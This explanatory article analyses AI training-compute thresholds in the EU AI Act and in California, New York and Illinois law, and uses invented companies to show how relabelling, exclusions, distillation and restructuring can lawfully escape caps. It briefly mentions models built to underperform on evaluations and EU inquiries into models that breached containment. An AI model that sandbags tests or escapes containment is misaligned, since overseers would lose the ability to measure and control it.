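# Numerical caps on AI training compute and capability, and whether they survive reclassification

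## What a numerical cap on AI limits, and how a label can change it

A numerical cap on artificial intelligence is a limit expressed as a number in a law, an export rule or a treaty proposal. The number may measure the computation used to train a model, the speed of a chip, or performance on a test. A cap covers only a certain category, such as "general-purpose models" or "commercial developers", and people can change which category a model or a company falls into without changing the model or company itself. This reclassification can free it from a cap that nobody has repealed or broken.

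### Counting the operations

The AI models these rules address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs data through a model, mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from FLOP/s, the number of operations hardware performs per second. In their example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

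For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

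6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

These are realistic quantities. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

Most of the numbers in AI rules are powers of ten, which makes them look closer together than they are. The table keeps the 15 trillion tokens fixed and varies the size of the model. Its last column uses the other common estimation method, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out. This method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The column assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed.

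| Training compute | Dense model that needs it for 15 trillion tokens | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 11 billion parameters | 2 days |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (the worked example) | 70 billion parameters | 15 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 111 billion parameters | 23 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 trillion parameters | 234 days |

For comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta planned its largest Llama 3 model around a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The table holds the data fixed, but in practice developers enlarge the model and the data together, so ten times the compute yields much less than ten times the parameters. One of the methods in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*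 (2022) pairs 280 billion parameters with about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a trillion parameters with about 1.6 × 10^26.

The word "dense" matters because many newer models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active on any token. With the active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the model's 17 trillion training tokens. Using the total by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about thirty times as much and above a 10^25 threshold.

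### What happens at the number

A cap can be a ceiling, which nobody may exceed, or a trigger, which a developer may exceed but only by taking on extra duties. The European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold is a trigger. A company that crosses it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still train and sell the model. Most numerical AI thresholds now in law work this way. Ceilings on training compute appear mainly in proposals for international agreements, and some proposals combine ceilings with triggers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify thresholds. One of the four, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27.

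Researchers disagree about whether compute should serve as a ceiling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too loose a guide to risk to settle whether a risky activity may go ahead, and should instead prompt closer scrutiny and some precautions. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want training above a set amount of compute stopped outright. They accept that the measure is indirect, but use it because tests for dangerous abilities cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. The two camps differ less about the quality of the measure than about which mistake is worse. A harmless model that crosses a threshold for scrutiny loses its developer some time and money on testing, while a ceiling prevents the model from being made at all.

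Caps also differ in what they limit. Input caps limit what goes into a model, such as compute, chips or the number of parameters. Performance caps limit what a model can do, measured by a test score or by the length of task it can finish by itself (in the hours a skilled person would need). Release limits restrict what a company may offer to users, and can leave a stronger model inside the company untouched. Officials can apply an input cap before a training run begins, but they can't check a performance cap until there is a model to test.

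### Why lawmakers settled on compute

That difference in timing explains much of the appeal of compute. Tying rules to dangerous abilities would be more direct, as Belfield concedes, but developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after release. By then someone may have stolen or misused it. By contrast, *Recital 112* of the EU's AI Act notes that training takes "considerable planning", including allocating computing resources in advance, so a company can know before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold.

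With a compute threshold, lawmakers also don't have to argue about what counts as dangerous and how to test for it. Heim and Koessler point out that evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in the wording of a question can produce large changes in the answer, and that a company can choose flattering tests or build a model to underperform on them. Counting operations avoids most of these problems, and a cloud provider can check the count without seeing the model's design or data. A high threshold also excludes small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

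Compute is a convenient measure of risk but an inaccurate one. More compute tends to lower a model's error in training, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler point out that each of these links is loose, which makes compute a very crude proxy, or measurable stand-in, for risk. The European Commission gives the example of a model built only to transcribe speech. Such a model may use 10^24 FLOP, ten times the number that normally marks a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, and still be too narrow to count as one.

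Parameter count would have been an even simpler measure than training compute, but a worse one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists two models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, that used almost the same training compute, 5.5 × 10^23 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla was the better model because its makers trained it on about four times as much data. A limit of 100 billion parameters would have caught only Gopher, the weaker model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, works out to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Gopher, with one thirty-fifth of the parameters. Developers can also prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. Training compute reflects both size and data, so lawmakers need only one number.

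### Four ways out of a cap

Suppose a country bans commercial developers from training any general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Larkmoor, an invented company, wants to train a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula, this takes 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, 44 per cent over the limit. Larkmoor could break the law by building a secret data centre, or it could look for one of four ways to carry out the run lawfully.

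Larkmoor might start with the label on the model. If the ceiling covers general-purpose models, it can register this one as a software-engineering tool, even though a model that writes programs from ordinary English instructions will also do many other things. Or it can call the model a research prototype. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has an exception for models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The exception is reasonable, since a law shouldn't treat every experiment as a product, but it means that whether a model is covered can depend on when the experiment ends.

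If Larkmoor can't change the label, it can change its own status instead. The ceiling applies to commercial developers, so the company moves the run to a non-profit institute that it funds, or persuades the defence ministry to name it a contractor under a carve-out (an exemption written into the rule). The same engineers use the same chips, but on paper a different kind of body is doing the work.

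A change of purpose takes longer and attracts less notice. Suppose the law lets licensed developers exceed the ceiling for disease research, and Larkmoor obtains a licence and trains a model under it. Two years later the health ministry asks to use the model to detect fraudulent claims, and then the police ask to use it too. Each request looks modest compared with the one before. The model's registration and developer haven't changed, but the permitted purpose has grown to cover most of what the ceiling was meant to prevent.

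The fourth way is to change the counting rule or the number. Suppose that 7 trillion of Larkmoor's 20 trillion tokens belong to post-training, the further training of a finished base model. If the regulator decides to count only the earlier stage, the total falls to 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the run is legal, although the computation is the same. Experts disagree about whether to count the later stage. The EU's lawmakers included fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (*Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission). Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only the large initial run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns that run, that fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent to the compute, and that measuring every modified version again would be impractical. They also report that improvements made after the initial run, which their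 rule would not count, can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Legislators could simply raise Larkmoor's ceiling to 10^26. The European Commission, for example, first proposed 10^22 FLOP as its marker for a general-purpose model and settled on 10^23 after a public consultation in 2025, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission explained that the smaller models among its original examples came from academic and non-profit researchers, whom the law was not really aimed at. That reason is sensible, and so is much reclassification, because a cap should change if it covers the wrong things.

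None of the four ways requires concealment, which is the problem that most work on enforcement addresses. The measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list include on-site inspectors, satellite surveillance and registries of chip locations. An inspector at Larkmoor's data centre would find the run, check its papers and see no violation.

If the 10^25 line were a trigger, Larkmoor could use the same four moves to avoid some duties, rather than to get permission. It could also take the easier course of crossing the line and complying with the law. Companies therefore probably have less reason to dispute categories under a trigger than under a ceiling, though how much less depends on how heavy the duties are.

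### Two tests of durability

A cap has lasted if its number has stayed in force and it still restrains what it was meant to restrain. For a trigger, the second condition is that the duties still fall on the models or companies they were meant to cover.

If Larkmoor relabels its model, the 10^25 ceiling stays in force but no longer restrains anything Larkmoor wants to do. A cap can also weaken without any relabeling, because the compute needed for a given level of ability falls over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a company can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or spending more compute when the model answers a question. The last method adds nothing to the training total. Every regime that *Beyond Training* surveys bases its duties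 on training compute, and none bases any on the compute a model uses in operation.

A legislature can also keep the restraint by changing the number, as when it lowers the cap because training has become more efficient. A revision is therefore not in itself a failure, and a figure left unchanged for ten years is weak evidence of success. Checking whether the restraint has survived is harder than checking whether the number has, because it requires some record of what the cap was meant to prevent, and a bare number does not contain one.

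## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP line

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider, meaning the company or public body that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must follow rules on documentation and copyright. Providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have heavier duties, because lawmakers believed that the most advanced models could do widespread harm to public safety, health or fundamental rights. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP provisionally puts a model in the upper tier. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute, so a model can enter or leave the tier without any change in its training compute.

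### Entering and leaving the upper tier

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is that the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet the first condition once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

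Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model crosses the line, or after it learns that the model will cross. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks providers to estimate total training compute before they start the main training run, and to keep counting if the estimate is below the line. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method. The Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error, so a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could use 1.04 × 10^25 without notifying.

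Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission advises it to add details of the model's size, data and training methods. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission considers the risk still present and treats the safeguards as part of how the provider meets its duties. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

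The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June 2026. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

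The provider of a model above the line has to show that the model should leave the tier, while the Commission has to find models below the line and show that they should enter it.

### Duties and fines

Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from theft and misuse. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they can follow the official code of practice or show that they comply in another adequate way.

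Developers of open models also lose exemptions when a model enters the upper tier. Below it, a provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Such a provider also need not appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until that deadline, two models with the same training compute can have different obligations because one came out a few weeks earlier. The Commission gained its power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), so the percentage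 applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Failure to notify can itself lead to a fine.

The Commission first used its investigatory powers on 29 August 2026, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. Later requests asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models had breached containment, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported in November 2026. Incidents prompted these requests, rather than disputes over compute totals.

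### What counts towards the total

The Act doesn't define in detail which compute counts, so the Commission's guidelines supply much of the definition. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower marker of 10^23 FLOP, they count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters.

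Larkmoor, the invented company from the previous section, can illustrate the rule. It now trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It also has a larger model write 2 trillion tokens of text and adds the best quarter to the training data. Writing text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training.

| Larkmoor's computation | FLOP | Does it count? |
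|---|---|---|
| Main run: 100 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| A 300-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion private tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded text |
| Training on the 0.5 trillion tokens that Larkmoor keeps | 0.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| **Total for the threshold** | **1.08 × 10^25** | |
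| Failed experiments and safety tests | 1.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Original training of the 300-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^25 | No |

Larkmoor exceeds the line by 8 per cent and has to notify the Commission. If it could count only the text it kept, its total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have to notify. But the Commission requires providers to include discarded text, since Larkmoor needed all of it to find the best quarter. Providers may leave out the compute behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. If the same 2 trillion tokens were already freely available online, Larkmoor's total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

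The last row of the table matters most. Training a smaller model on the output of a larger one is a form of distillation, and it passes on some of the larger model's ability. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model, which here is two and a half times everything Larkmoor has to count. This exclusion is practical, because a company using someone else's model may not know how much compute went into it, and counting the same run again for every descendant would bring in many small models. But it also gives developers a lawful way to obtain a strong model with a low total. If Larkmoor instead merged the larger model's parameters into its own, it would have to include the compute that produced them.

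All of these figures come from the provider. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check reported compute totals.

### When a user becomes the provider

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the European Commission didn't want to treat all of them as providers. Under its guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

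Suppose Brightwell, another invented company, adapts Larkmoor's finished model for hospitals. A third of the original model's 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.6 × 10^24. To pass that mark with 100 billion parameters, Brightwell would have to train on more than 6 trillion tokens. That is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the mark. If Brightwell did pass it, the law would presume that its version also has high-impact capabilities, and Brightwell would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

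The rule seems to leave a gap for models just below the line. Suppose Brightwell starts from a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and adds 3.2 × 10^24, or 40 per cent. Brightwell becomes the provider and has to count the original model's training compute, so its total is 1.12 × 10^25 and it must notify. If it adds only 2.4 × 10^24, or 30 per cent, the total of 1.04 × 10^25 is still above the line, but Brightwell doesn't become the provider and the original developer didn't do the extra training. On a straightforward reading of the guidelines, nobody has to notify.

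The Commission could respond that the one-third threshold is only an indication and that the change was significant anyway. The original developer can't create this situation by hiring Brightwell, because the guidelines treat work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. The gap is open only to companies that are really separate, so it is less useful for deliberate evasion but no less likely to arise in ordinary business.

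A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer clearly rules out the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company takes over the provider's duties.

### Leaving the Act through research or defence

Two research exclusions take a model out of the Act altogether, whatever its training compute. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

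A developer could train a model above 10^25 FLOP as a research project and would have no duty to the Commission as long as it remained one. But the guidelines call for notification from providers who are training, or planning to train, a model above the line "with a view to placing the model on the market". The start of the duty therefore depends on the company's intentions, which are much harder to check than its chips.

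A model can lose the exclusion even if the company never releases it. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A laboratory whose unreleased model runs its customer service would be covered. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that only helps engineers design the next one.

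The defence exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor can benefit as much as a ministry. The July 2026 amendments, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

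Suppose Larkmoor sells its 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP model to businesses and then licenses it to a defence ministry. The ministry's use is outside the Act, even if the ministry modifies the model first. Larkmoor's own duties continue for as long as it keeps the model on the civilian market. Under Recital 24 of the Act, which explains the exclusion, a provider that offers a system for both military and civilian purposes likewise has to comply.

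Even a version made only for the ministry might not be fully exempt. The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions AI "systems", which are finished applications, while the 10^25 line concerns the "models" inside them. The research exclusions mention both. On a literal reading, Larkmoor's military version is still a general-purpose model on the EU market, so the Act still covers it. A court might instead decide it makes little sense to exempt a military system while regulating its main component, particularly as the Act leaves national security to the member states. A ministry that trains a model for its own forces largely avoids the question because it puts nothing on the market.

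The exclusion ends if the ministry lends its system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily. Under recital 24, the system then comes within the Act, and the body using it for the new purpose must make sure it complies. This is a sensible answer to gradual changes of purpose, because the legal category depends on each use rather than on the system's original label. But it works only if someone notices the change, and military users seldom publish what they do with their software.

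### The argument over compute as a proxy

Well before these duties applied, researchers were debating whether training compute was a good enough measure. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. *Beyond Training* reports her argument that they don't account for improvements developers can make to a model's performance after training, and that they depend on a stable relationship between compute and ability that the evidence doesn't support. The same year, Heim and Koessler defended the measure as a first filter. They argued that a regulator could use it to choose which models to examine, then use other evidence to decide what precautions each one needed.

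Both papers are dated in one respect, because they came out before companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. Such a model can use far more compute on a hard question than on an easy one. Larkmoor's model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, and one that requires 500,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^17, a thousand times as much. The model can also attempt a problem many times and choose the best result. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way counts towards the training total, but the compute it uses to answer questions does not.

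*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it answers. These figures are illustrative, not experimental, and a hundredfold reduction is unlikely to apply to every kind of task. The extra compute also costs money each time the model is used, whereas an ability acquired in training is available to every user. But the direction of the effect is clear, and a reduction of just over threefold would be enough to bring a model from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to below the 10^25 line.

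A regulator also can't assume that the model trained with the most compute is the most capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI had put relatively more effort into post-training. Both models were presumably above 10^25 FLOP, so the case doesn't show that the EU line missed anything.

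These objections are weaker against a presumption that the Commission and providers can correct than they would be against a ceiling. *Beyond Training* itself accepts training compute as a useful first screen, which is close to what Heim and Koessler had proposed. Models below the line remain a problem. Distillation and extra compute at the time of use both produce capable models with low training totals, and the Act relies on the Commission to designate them. The Commission has to find each model by some other means, assess it and decide whether to designate it, whereas the main attraction of the threshold was that providers would come forward by themselves.

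### Whether to move the line

Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically.

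The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act under Article 51(3), which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The article requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks or other indicators alongside compute.

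People disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall because the upper tier serves two purposes. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that this level isn't fixed. By that standard, the threshold should rise as the leading models grow. But the Act also covers harm to public safety, and a model that could help someone cause serious harm in 2023 doesn't become safer because stronger ones exist. A threshold meant to catch a given level of danger should fall as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Better algorithms, which Article 51(3) gives as one reason for revising the threshold, are therefore grounds for lowering it, while France and Germany want to raise it.

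A single increase in the threshold wouldn't last long either. Ansari reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold rise to 10^26 FLOP would offset about 20 months of growth. If the threshold stays the same, it covers more models each year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months, and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

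No delegated act changing the number had appeared by December 2026. Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Article 51 with the wording lawmakers adopted in 2024, and the company checked its copy against the EU's consolidated legal text.

The rebuttal procedure may relieve some of the pressure in the meantime. When the Commission considers a provider's argument, it looks at how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and how it compares with the most advanced models at that time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023, but each year its provider has a better case for leaving the tier. The Commission could thus raise the threshold in practice, case by case, without changing the number in the Act.

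## United States thresholds for developers

American rules for AI developers mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The number first appeared in a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months, and California, New York and Illinois have since written it into law. Under these rules, developers may train models above the threshold, but doing so brings legal duties. In the three states, the heavier duties also depend on the company's revenue, so a model's legal position can change when its developer is sold.

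### The federal order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The Secretary of Commerce could change the threshold, and Belfield expected it to rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems.

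For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. On an ordinary reading of "primarily", a company had to report a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations if sequences made up 60 per cent of its data, but not if they made up 40 per cent and general text made up the rest.

The order also covered computing clusters. According to Ansari, the reporting threshold was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second combined with network connections of 100 gigabits per second. That capacity equals about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed. At half that speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in 23 days.

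President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal threshold for developers has replaced it. Ansari considers the order proof that a government can administer compute-based reporting, but concedes that nobody tested the reports against a company trying to deceive. The order's lower threshold for biological models has also disappeared, because the state laws cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data and suited to many tasks. A specialised biology model probably falls outside these laws, however much compute it used.

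### From a cost test to a revenue test

California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047 of 2024, combined the compute threshold with a cost threshold. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that figure would have risen as computing became cheaper.

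Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill's successor, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It has no cost test but has a revenue test for the heavier duties. New York's RAISE Act also had a $100 million training-cost test until legislators adopted California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed those amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said Congress should have passed something similar but was unwilling, the Daily Herald reported.

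The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical". Only a handful of models have exceeded 10^26 operations so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

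### Whose compute counts

All three laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose Larkmoor trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Its total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a "frontier developer". The statutes don't mention synthetic data, distillation or failed experiments, all of which the European Commission's guidelines address.

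If Brightwell, a separate company, did the reinforcement learning instead, the same model might have no frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, and neither company has. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose compute counts, so Brightwell might be covered there.

A developer could also try to stay under a compute threshold by splitting the work between two subsidiaries, because the laws add together the revenue of affiliated companies but have no such rule for their compute. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should prevent this. The chapter that SB 53 added to California's code has no such definition.

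### What the revenue test adds

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of using its models internally. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial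 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, with a share of the state's costs | Yes, with a share of the state's costs |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |
| Exemptions | Where the law strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities; the Empire AI research consortium | No comparable exemption |
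| Who reviews the definitions | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | Emergency management agency, yearly from 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. All the affiliates' revenue counts, even revenue unrelated to AI, so a supermarket chain can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But none of the laws defines control. If a large technology company owns 40 per cent of a laboratory and supplies its chips, lawyers could argue either way about whether it controls the laboratory.

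Revenue also doesn't reliably reflect a company's resources. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little would fall below the revenue threshold. California's Department of Technology must check whether the "large" category still covers "well-resourced" developers, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office has wider powers, including the power to consider extra reporting requirements, but the act doesn't expressly let it change the thresholds.

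The main civil penalties in the three laws apply only to large developers. A developer with $499 million in revenue that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in all three states, but none of the acts sets a fine for that violation. In California, a mistreated whistleblower could still sue the company.

The registration rules in New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and failing to file one can cost $1,000 a day. A developer that files the statement and pays the state's charge meets the requirement, whatever the size of its model.

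### A developer is bought and spun off

Suppose Larkmoor has its 1.1 × 10^26-operation model and revenue of $450 million every year. On 1 July 2029 Castellan, an invented conglomerate with $20 billion in annual revenue and no frontier models, buys all of Larkmoor's shares. On 1 July 2031 it spins Larkmoor off as an independent company.

Before the sale, Larkmoor has only the basic duties. Castellan's revenue then makes Larkmoor a large frontier developer, but it is unclear when. In July 2029, the preceding calendar year is 2028, when Castellan had ample revenue but was not yet Larkmoor's affiliate. A regulator could count the 2028 revenue of all Larkmoor's current affiliates, or only of those it had in 2028.

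| | Counting current affiliates | Counting affiliates from the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor becomes a large developer | 1 July 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
| Illinois audit duty begins | 29 September 2029 | 1 April 2030 |
| Larkmoor stops being a large developer | 1 July 2031 | 1 January 2032, or 2033 if half a year of affiliation is enough |

When Larkmoor's status changes, all three states require it to publish a safety framework and report on internal risks. California and Illinois also require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. New York and Illinois require Larkmoor to register and pay its share of costs. Illinois also requires the audit, the only duty with a grace period, which lasts 90 days after a developer first qualifies.

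After the spin-off, Larkmoor no longer has these duties or faces most of the fines, although the model and the engineers may be the same. Larkmoor keeps the basic duties in California and New York, where a frontier developer is someone who "has trained" a frontier model. Illinois defines one as a person who "trains" a frontier model, so whether Larkmoor still qualifies there is slightly more open to dispute. Illinois also requires large developers to keep each audit report for five years beyond the model's deployment, but the act doesn't specify whether that duty continues once a developer no longer counts as large.

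The result is less certain if Castellan buys only the model and not the company. Castellan has not trained a frontier model, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer. New York and Illinois require a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, which suggests that legislators expected such sales. However, the filing duty applies to large frontier developers. The daily penalty for operating without a statement applies to "any person", so it might reach Castellan, but that clause concerns a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

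### Regulating the company instead of the model

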